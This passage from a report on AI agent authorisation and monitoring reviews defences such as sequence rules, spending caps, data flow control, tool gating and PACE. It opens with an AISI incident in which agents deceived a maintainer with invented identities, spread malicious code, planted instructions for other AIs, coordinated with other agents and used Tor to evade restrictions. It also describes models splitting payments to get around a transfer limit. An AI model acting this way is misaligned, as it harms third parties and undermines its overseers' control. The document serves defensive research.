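AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two simulated computer networks that AISI uses to measure hacking skill. An agent has to solve a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI made 122 runs with seven models. It gave the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

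The actions included the following:

- An agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.
- It sent people messages and files intended to make them, or their AI coding tools, run malicious code.
- It tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might read and obey them.
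- An agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called the episode with the maintainer its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

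AISI's technical controls permitted these kinds of action. Opening an account, posting a message, sending a file and proposing code need only ordinary internet access. The agents didn't break out of their *sandbox*, the environment that isolates them from AISI's other systems. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with safety training.

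The agents had AISI's technical permission to do things that GitHub, the site that hosted the project, prohibited. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service. One agent also used Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, to get around some restrictions on GitHub.

Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models behave this way, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

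The challenge was also faulty in some runs, which led the agent to believe it had no solution within the intended scope. That may have encouraged the agent to look elsewhere, but AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

It is hard to say which of the three adversaries this was. AISI thinks the agents were trying to complete the challenge it had set, so they may not have had a goal of their own. In Siu and colleagues' terms, that would make it capability misuse. But inventing people to pressure a maintainer is very different from misreading a directory name. An agent can apparently behave much like a hostile one while pursuing the task its operator assigned.

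Label checks would have given uneven protection here. The agent's malicious code contained no secrets for a confidentiality rule to protect. A strict integrity rule might have blocked the code proposal, because the agent had researched the maintainers online and its context would have been untrusted. But this would have been partly luck, since the idea of deceiving the maintainers doesn't seem to have come from those pages. The same rule would also have blocked harmless consequential actions after any web search. An integrity rule is better suited to the messages between agents, because an agent that finds them is reading text from a public website, and the rule can prevent such text from influencing consequential actions.

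### Breaking a spending limit without an attacker

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tests whether models obey a rule in their instructions once they have the tools to break it. Its simulated bank has a limit of $1,000 per transfer, and the instructions also prohibit *structuring*, which means splitting a payment to get around the limit.

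The study tested two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, on the same requests under three conditions. In the first, the model had no tools and could only reply in words. In the second, it could make transfers, and the simulator recorded violations but let them go through. In the third, the simulator blocked forbidden transfers and recorded the attempts.

There were five kinds of request. One kind was plain, and the others described the transfer as an internal adjustment, required arithmetic, claimed administrative authority, or described an emergency. None of the requests was written as an attack. Fifty requests of each kind, under three conditions and with two models, made 1,500 runs. The table gives the share of runs with tools in which the model attempted or completed a violation.

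| Request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic | 82% | 57% |
| Claimed authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama never recommended breaking the policy, but it could still break the policy when it had a transfer tool. Mistral's advice in conversation violated the policy in 2% of the authority requests and 18% each of the arithmetic and emergency requests, although the abstract claims perfect compliance in conversation for both models.

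Yu and colleagues report that, for arithmetic requests, Llama attempted violations in 82% of cases and completed them in 41%. They conclude that blocking can hide how often an agent tries to break a rule. This is true in principle, since a blocked transfer does no damage and an operator who counts only damage will miss the attempt. But the two figures are weak evidence for it. By the paper's definitions, attempts were measured with blocking and completed violations without it. If so, blocking can't explain why fewer violations were completed.

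The gap may just reflect how Yu and colleagues divided the runs. Each condition had 50 requests of each kind, and 41% of 50 is 20.5, which isn't a whole number. The figure makes more sense as 41 of the 100 runs with tools, half of which had blocking switched on. If so, Llama may have tried to break the rule equally often in both conditions.

An agent can get around a limit with permitted calls. In one example, a user asks for a $2,000 transfer and mentions the $1,000 limit. Without tools, the model refuses. With tools and no blocking, it makes two transfers of $1,000. With blocking, it tries to send the full $2,000, and the simulator stops the transfer.

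A monitor that checks only the size of each transfer would allow both $1,000 payments, even though the agent has broken the explicit ban on structuring. A monitor that kept a running total could catch this. Integrity labels wouldn't help, because the request came from the user, and no secret has leaked. It is unclear why the model's first call differed between the two conditions with tools, since the instructions were the same and Yu and colleagues had switched off randomness in its output.

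The numbers are a poor guide to how often current agents break rules, because both models are old and much weaker than today's best, and the experiment covers a single kind of task. The added complications also had no consistent effect, and Llama broke the rule far more often on plain requests than in emergencies. The experiment does show that an agent can break a known rule without an attacker, and that testing its answers in conversation may not reveal this.

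### Is this a security problem?

Bhattarai and Vu argue that security should control what a model is permitted to do, and that preventing harm through authorised actions is mainly a job for alignment, which shapes what the model is disposed to do. This division is useful because a monitor can enforce a written policy exactly, even against a hostile model, but nobody can write a policy that identifies every harmful action. Limiting security claims to what a monitor can enforce also makes operators less likely to mistake a proof about permissions for a proof of safety.

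The best reply is that training can't supply facts about a particular deployment. Even a well-meaning model may not know that `/production/database/` holds the only copy of the data, or that a colleague has left the pay team. Siu and colleagues similarly argue that training can't anticipate authorisation failures that depend on the setting. AISI's experience is also a warning, because AISI had relied partly on safety training to keep the agents from acting against real people.

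The boundary between the two fields also depends on which rules the operator writes. If the policy allows all deletions, destroying the database counts as an alignment failure. If the operator adds a rule protecting the database's directory, the same command becomes an authorisation violation that a monitor can block. So operators should check whether a rule could prevent a harm before they classify it as a training problem.

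The opposing view is that harm through permitted actions shows the operator granted too much authority. Willison (2026) says AISI "accidentally attacked other companies" in the UK test, which places the responsibility on the institute. AISI partly agrees, and now plans finer controls on network access and will require evaluators to justify giving agents any internet access. If its agents had been allowed to download approved tools but not to post on GitHub, they couldn't have proposed the malicious code there.

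The best reply to this view is that the authority needed for a useful task often includes the authority to do harm. A storage agent has to delete things, and whether a particular deletion is harmless may depend on whether a backup exists. In work by Siu and colleagues, one researcher examined all 45 attack goals in AgentDojo and the web-agent benchmark WASP and came up with a plausible legitimate reason for each. For example, an attacker might want an agent to email a user's passport and bank details to an outsider, but a user might request the same thing for a visa application. We can't infer how common such requests are from one person's invented scenarios, but the scenarios do show that an operator can't remove every dangerous action without also losing some legitimate work.

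Each view is right about some cases, and a practical test is whether the agent could have done its job without the harmful call. AISI's agents didn't need to contact strangers to solve the challenge as intended, so narrower authority was the right remedy. The same probably applies to the storage agent, which could have had permission to delete only temporary files. Deriving permissions from the user's request takes this approach further. But the user with the suspicious transaction had asked for exactly the call that the agent made. The agent couldn't have done that task without permission to change passwords, so a good outcome depended on the model's judgement or on somebody checking it.

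## Rules over sequences, amounts and tasks

Data labels can't stop an agent from making the same payment ten times or deleting the only copy of a database. To prevent such harms, an operator can write rules that restrict the order of calls, the amounts involved, how the agent derives one record from another, or what the agent may do for a particular request. These rules come closer to describing the outcome the operator wants, but someone has to write each one, and it covers only the cases that person thought of.

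### Rules about the order of calls

Suppose an operator wants to require approval for any outbound message the agent sends after reading payroll. A monitor can enforce this rule with a small *state machine*, which lists the situations the agent can be in and the events that move it from one to another.

| Situation | The agent reads payroll | A person approves a message | The agent tries to send a message |
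|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll not read | Move to "payroll read" | No change | Allow |
| Payroll read | No change | Move to "message approved" | Block |
| Message approved | No change | No change | Allow only the approved message, then move to "payroll read" |

The return to "payroll read" matters because otherwise one approval would let the agent send messages for the rest of the session.

This rule would have stopped the original salary email, whether the model was following planted text, had misread the distribution list or was deliberately leaking the salaries. The operator only has to list the tools that read payroll and the tools that send things out, without labeling any data. But the rule applies regardless of what a message contains, so it also blocks harmless messages such as a lunch order. It misses payroll data that the agent saved in its notes during an earlier session, because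 a new session starts in the first row. It also misses any tool that can send data out but that the operator forgot to list, such as `fetch_url`.

Sequence rules are more useful against harms that labels don't address at all. If a folder has one backup, a monitor can count the copies and block deletion of the last one. To do this, it needs a correct record of which files are copies of each other.

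A state machine can also track a record instead of a session. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) describes a purchase order that may change from "created" to "approved" only after a manager has reviewed it. The database compares the old and new versions of the order and can check that the approver is in a table of managers. Because the database stores the order's status, the agent can't reset it by starting a new session.

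### Deriving the rules from hazards

An operator has to think of a sequence rule before a monitor can enforce it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes finding such rules with *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). Safety engineers use STPA in aviation and for autonomous vehicles to look for accidents that arise from how parts of a system interact, even when no part has failed.

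Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, update an event and send email. A user books a noon appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The user agrees to move the meeting to 3 p.m. The agent moves it, then reveals the medical appointment in its email to colleagues, even though nobody has attacked the agent.

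The analysis goes as follows:

1. **List the people affected.** These are the user and the other people attending the events.
2. **Turn what they value into losses.** The user values privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private information. The others value timely news, so another loss is hearing late about a change.
3. **Find behaviour that could cause each loss.** For example, the agent might put private information in an email.
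4. **Write requirements for the losses that matter.** Notifications must leave out private information unless the user authorises it. The agent must promptly tell all other attendees about any change.
5. **Turn the requirements into rules that software can check.** Event details are private to people who aren't attending, anything derived from them is at least as private, and an email must leave out data private to its recipient. After each `update_event`, the agent's next calls must send one email to every attendee.

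The privacy rule covers information flow, and the notification rule covers sequence. Doshi and colleagues give the software four responses to a call or flow: forbid it, require it, allow it without asking, or ask the user. For instance, the software could automatically allow the first notification to each attendee but ask the user before including anything private.

The two rules can conflict. To find the clash, the agent has to list the events, which puts the medical appointment in the model's context. If everything the model writes takes the label of its context, the agent can't send any of it to Bob, although the sequence rule requires an email to him. Doshi and colleagues mention a conservative policy that blocks all email after the agent lists events, which would prevent every notification. They also suggest hiding unrelated events before the model writes, or using approved templates.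 A template seems the better choice here, because the email needs only the meeting's title and its new time.

A monitor that can only refuse calls also can't make the agent send the notifications, so the software may have to send them itself.

Doshi and colleagues have so far tested the approach only on a description of the agent in Alloy, a logic-based modelling language. Alloy's analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences that leak private data into an email when the rules were absent, but found none when they were applied. Harmless sequences, such as moving a meeting and notifying everyone, remained possible. This is a good check that the rules can work together, but it doesn't rule out a leak in a longer sequence, and it involved no language model or real calendar. The component that would enforce the rules in a working agent is still only planned.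 It would rely on labels supplied with each tool, which someone must write and the operator must trust.

Even a perfect implementation of both rules could let the agent move the wrong meeting. If it moves an important client meeting to make room for a haircut and promptly tells everyone, it satisfies both. Doshi and colleagues mention this danger, but neither rule addresses it. STPA makes the search for hazards more systematic, but the people doing it can still leave one out.

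### Limits on totals

Suppose an agent may make payments of up to $1,000 each. It makes the same $900 payment ten times, like the shop's agent that kept repeating a refund. Each payment is under the cap, but together they take $9,000 out of the account.

The operator adds a cap of $2,000 a day. Let *s* be the amount the agent has already paid that day. The monitor allows a new payment *x* only if

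*x* ≤ 1,000 and *s* + *x* ≤ 2,000.

The first payment brings the total to $900 and the second to $1,800. The third would bring it to $2,700, so the monitor blocks it and the remaining seven. This reduces the loss from $9,000 to $1,800. The limit applies regardless of why the model makes the payments, so it works against all three adversaries.

The details of the count matter:

- The monitor should count a payment when the agent sends it. If it waits for the bank's confirmation, it will miss payments that are still on their way.
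- Agents that share an account must share a count. Suppose they have spent $900 and two of them request another $900 at the same moment. If each check sees only the first $900, both payments pass and the total reaches $2,700. The monitor therefore has to reserve the money in the same step as it checks the limit.
- If the count restarts at midnight, the agent can pay $1,800 just before midnight and $1,800 just after. A limit over any 24 hours prevents this, but still allows $60,000 over 30 days.

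The finance team is probably best placed to choose the spending cap because it knows what normal spending looks like. But the cap can't distinguish genuine payments from fraudulent ones. It allows a single $900 payment to a fraudster but delays the third of three genuine $900 bills. Similar counters can limit how many emails an agent sends, files it deletes or customer records it reads.

### Data flow control

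Sometimes an amount is acceptable only if it came from a particular kind of record. *Data flow control*, which researchers at Columbia University published in June 2026, lets an operator write rules about how a database query derives new records from existing ones.

In the main example, an agent prepares a tax return. It reads a table of receipts and adds a row for each one to a table of expenses, with the percentage to deduct. US law allows a deduction of only half the cost of a meal, but the agent enters an $80 dinner at 100%.

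Access control can't express this limit, because the agent needs to read every receipt, including those for meals, and to write expenses, including some at 100%. DAPLab, the Columbia lab behind the project, points out that an ordinary check on the expenses table doesn't work either, because the category "meal" is in the receipts table. Summers instead writes a short rule that names a source (the receipts), a sink (the expenses), a condition that links the two tables, and what the database should do with a row that fails the condition.

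The rule applies when a query reads from the receipts and writes to the expenses. Each new expense from a meal receipt must be deducted at 50% or less. The database leaves out any row that breaks this limit, so the dinner doesn't go in at 100%. The agent can enter it again at 50%, for a deduction of $40.

To enforce this, the database must track each expense's *provenance*, meaning which receipt produced it. Storing the provenance of every query can make a database thousands of times slower. Summers avoids this slowdown with Passant, a program that rewrites each query so that the database checks the rule while it computes the answer. In DAPLab's example, the check increases a query's time from 100 milliseconds to 100.11.

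Another rule requires every expense to come from a real receipt, so the agent can't invent expenses. The system can also cancel a batch of expenses if their total exceeds a threshold. But it checks one query at a time, so an agent could split the batch in two and stay under the threshold both times, unless the rule also uses a stored total.

An agent can also get around the meal rule by copying the receipts into an intermediate table and creating the expenses from there. This is a database version of permission laundering, and DAPLab says it is working on the problem. The rule also relies on the information in the receipts, so a dinner filed under "travel" passes at 100%, and a birthday dinner with no business purpose passes at 50%. Whoever writes the rule needs to know both the law and the database.

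DAPLab also tested whether language models could check the meal rule. In each test, a model judged ten queries, five of which broke the rule. No model got more than half right, and the better one got half by rejecting every query. The models saw the rule, the query and its results, but not how the data had flowed. The test therefore shows that a checker needs to know the data flow, but not that a model would fail if given it.

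*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents' tool calls by treating each call as a new row in a table. In one example, a user asks for Joyce's healthcare records, but the agent can't find them and returns Jake's instead. A rule can allow a social security number in the answer only if it belongs to the patient named in the request. This rule catches the error even though there is no attacker. An integrity rule would miss it if both records were trusted.

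When a call breaks a rule, the software shows the agent that rule and suggests which data to use. Summers and colleagues tested this on AgentDyn with the model Qwen3 235B. Attack success fell to about zero however the software responded to a violation, but the effect on legitimate tasks varied. Ending the task at the first violation reduced task completion by 36.2 percentage points, and a generic warning reduced it by 10.5. Specific advice raised it by 6.5 points, to 61%. Part of this protection still depends on a language model, which looks for planted instructions in documents that also contain information the agent needs.

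### Does the model know what the user allowed?

The rule about Joyce's records makes sense only if the user asked about Joyce. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that agent safety generally depends on information such as what the user asked for, and that the model doesn't have it.

They begin with harmful text, such as instructions for wrongdoing. The harm is in the text itself, so a model can learn to recognise and refuse it. But the call `delete_user(7731)` may be routine or disastrous, depending on whether the user granted the authority to delete that account. Let *G* be the authority the user granted and auth(*a*) the authority that action *a* exercises. The action is within its authority if

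auth(*a*) ⊆ *G*.

Li and Zhao argue that *G* isn't in the text the model reads, so training can't teach the model to stay within it. A monitor outside the model has to hold *G* and make the comparison.

Li and Zhao also criticise tests that record only whether an agent refused or complied. Such a test gives the same score to two agents that complete the same task, even if one has access to a single folder and the other to the whole account. They would measure separately whether an agent completes the task, stays within its authority and resists planted instructions.

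Agents seem to exceed their authority even without an attacker. In research that Li and Zhao cite, agents used only the privileges they needed from start to finish on fewer than 15% of requests. One cause is that a broad tool often needs fewer arguments than a narrow one, so it is easier to call.

The user's request is in the model's context and often reveals part of *G*, so the claim that the model lacks the information is too strong. In Li and Zhao's opening example, a planted instruction asks an agent to delete an account to demonstrate a feature. The ordinary model refuses, while a version trained to reject prompt injections complies in 78% of such attacks. The ordinary model had no list of granted rights, but it could apparently infer enough to refuse.

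An operator can also write the limits into the model's instructions, but the model may ignore them, as Llama did with the transfer limit in the simulated bank. An external monitor applies *G* every time, which is the better argument for using one. Somebody still has to supply *G*, and Li and Zhao list how to do this for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem.

They also suggest that an external monitor makes it reasonable to remove defensive training from the model. That may be right for training that makes the model worse. But a monitor that checks only authority can't stop the model from misusing authority the user granted, so the model's judgement still matters.

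### Showing the agent only the tools it needs now

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) fits permissions to a task by hiding tools. Its method, *risk-aware causal gating*, uses a description of each tool that lists the facts the tool needs and produces, its risk and the authorisation it requires. At each step, the software looks for a sequence of tools that leads from the known facts to the user's goal, and shows the agent only the next tool in that sequence. It hides a risky tool until a trusted step has supplied the authorisation.

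Suppose a user asks for a summary of Dana's email about the budget. The agent's route is to search for the email, read it and summarise it. `send_email` isn't on that route, so an instruction planted in Dana's email can't make the agent use that tool. If the user wants to send a reply, `send_email` appears on the route only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

The software chooses the route with the lowest score, which favours safer routes even when they take longer. A route scores one point per step, plus λ times the risk of its tools, where a high-risk tool counts as 4 and a low-risk tool as 0. With λ = 2, deleting something in one step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, while a route of four low-risk steps scores 4. If no trusted step can supply a missing authorisation, the software shows no risky tool and asks the user for help.

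Iyer and Babu tested the method on their own 100-tool benchmark. A simulated agent obeyed every planted instruction if it could see the necessary tool, so every attack succeeded when all tools were visible. Choosing tools by route alone reduced the attack success rate to 25%, and also considering risk and authorisation reduced it to zero, with no loss of legitimate tasks. The rate also fell from 25% to zero in tests with seven language models.

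These results mostly follow from the design, since an agent can't call a tool that the software has removed. The 25% is the share of tasks that Iyer and Babu gave a dangerous shortcut. When they let planted text forge the authorisation, the attack success rate went back to 25%. The method doesn't prevent misuse of a visible tool, such as calling it with harmful arguments, or harm from combining tools that look safe individually.

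The benchmark also shows how hard it is to define authorisation. For example, `read_file` supplies the fact `deletion_approved`, which makes `delete_file` available. Reading a file may confirm that the agent has found the right one, but it doesn't show that the user wants the file deleted.

### PACE

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, check what each call would do, instead of hiding tools. Their system, published in October 2026, works in five steps:

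1. It compiles the user's request into a grant that limits the purpose, resources, arguments, budget and duration of what the agent may do, and how far it may delegate. It uses only the authenticated request, meaning text it knows came from the user, so planted text can't widen the grant.
2. When the model proposes a call, PACE freezes the arguments and lists the call's effects. Each effect includes an operation, the thing it acts on and whether the result is lasting.
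3. A *path check* looks for routes by which untrusted or protected data could reach an unsafe effect, and proposes a way to cut them, such as blocking the call.
4. An *effect check* compares the effects with the grant. It has nine conditions, including that the user authorised the operation, that it stays within the budget and that it respects confidentiality.
5. PACE runs, changes or blocks the call and records the result for later checks.

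Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Priya's £300 invoice, and PACE compiles this into permission for one payment to Priya of up to £300. If a planted instruction leads the agent to try to pay somebody else, the effect check blocks the payment. The check also blocks a mistaken payment of £3,000, which an integrity rule could let through. It still allows the £300 payment if Priya never did the work.

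Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. On AgentDojo's most successful group of attacks, PACE cut the success rate from 48% to 0% with Qwen-3.8-27B, from 99.8% to 5.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 100% to 8.1% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Compared with other defences on 79 combinations of model and attack type, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 and tied for lowest in 14. It reduced the agents' scores on legitimate work by at most three points on any full benchmark. Its weakest result in the main comparison was on a version of InjecAgent, where 30.8% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna.

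In a smaller test, an attacker that could adapt to the defence succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without PACE and on none with it. Because there were so few targets, the true success rate with PACE could still be as high as about 11%. All the targets lay outside the user's grant, so the test doesn't cover attacks that misuse granted authority.

Li and colleagues also switched parts of PACE on and off in 1,167 cases, using Qwen. The complete version has a third part, which adapts blocked calls so the agent can continue.

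| Parts switched on | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | PASB attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 41.4% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0% | 31.0% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Effect check only | 0% | 0% | 64.6% | 36.7% |
| All three | 0% | 0% | 67.2% | 33.3% |

PASB is a benchmark for personal assistants. The effect check provides most of the security by itself, while the path check also blocks most legitimate work. Even with all three parts, PACE halves the number of AgentDyn tasks completed in this sample. The loss was below three points on the full AgentDyn benchmark, which has a different mix of tasks, so an operator's loss could be well above three points.

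PACE's proofs cover a stricter version than the one tested. The tested version can run a call that the path check blocked if the effect check accepts it, and it can repair a call without checking the repaired version. The security claims also assume that PACE compiles the user's request correctly.

### What does "free some disk space" allow?

That assumption is hard to satisfy. Suppose an operator asks the storage agent to free some disk space. Let *G* be the set of deletions the operator would approve, and *G*′ the set that the software treats as approved. A monitor can guarantee that every deletion is in *G*′. But if deleting the production database is in *G*′ but not in *G*, the monitor lets the agent delete it. If deleting old logs is in *G* but not in *G*′, the monitor blocks the deletion even though the operator would approve it.

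A program that reads only the request can't work out *G*, because the request doesn't contain the answer. The program could examine the disk for clues, but a stranger may have written some of the files and could have falsely described the database as an old copy in one of them.

The rules in *Environment Steering* have the same problem. The software has a language model extract facts from the user's request. For one shopping task, the model extracted the action ("buy a smart watch"), the product ("smart watch"), the recipient (the user) and the authorised destinations for private data (none). These facts include no price limit, so a rule based on them could stop the agent from buying diet pills but not an absurdly expensive watch. If a request is broad, the software instructs the model to copy the relevant phrase as text, and someone or something still has to decide later whether an action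 fits that phrase.

Summers and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 draft the rules and checked them by hand. They acknowledge that some rules may still be too strict or too loose, and that others may be missing. On AgentDojo, overly strict rules made an agent running on Kimi K2.5 complete fewer tasks. The benchmark requests were short, so everyday requests could well be harder.

An interpreter that reads only the user's request is protected from text planted elsewhere, but it can still make mistakes. If the same model interprets the request and carries it out, it may misread the request in the same way both times, and a model with its own goal could grant itself broad permissions. Ordinary code avoids that danger, but it can interpret only the kinds of request its programmers foresaw.

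One reply is to use narrow defaults. The operator could decide in advance that "free some disk space" covers only temporary files unless the user names more. A misunderstanding then does little harm, but the agent may not finish the task. If the server needs 20 GB and the temporary files take up only 6 GB, the agent has to report that it needs permission to delete more. This is better than guessing, because a user will notice an unfinished task sooner than an overly wide permission.

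Another approach is to make actions reversible. The agent could move files to a holding folder for a week instead of deleting them, but the folder must be on a different disk if the aim is to free space. Moving a live database would interrupt the service even if nobody lost any data. DAPLab describes a related method in which an agent tries changes on an isolated branch of a database and discards the branch if the changes would do damage. This works only if something detects the damage in time, and it can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

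PACE is also less strict with calls whose effects are reversible. The tested version can allow a call that fails the authorisation or budget check if the call's description marks its effects as reversible, with no outside recipient and no lasting effects. This seems reasonable for creating a draft, but a wrong description could let a harmful call through.

The agent can also ask the user, preferably after checking the disk. "May I delete 14 GB of logs older than 90 days from this folder?" is a much better question than "May I delete files?", because the answer settles what the original request left open. Asking once about the whole plan also causes less approval fatigue than asking about each file. But the user may not know that the logs are the only record of last quarter's orders, and could authorise a deletion that destroys it.

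An operator can combine these replies by letting the agent delete temporary files and move old logs to other storage, but requiring approval for anything else. The agent then can't delete the production database unless somebody approves the deletion or the database is stored in a temporary folder.
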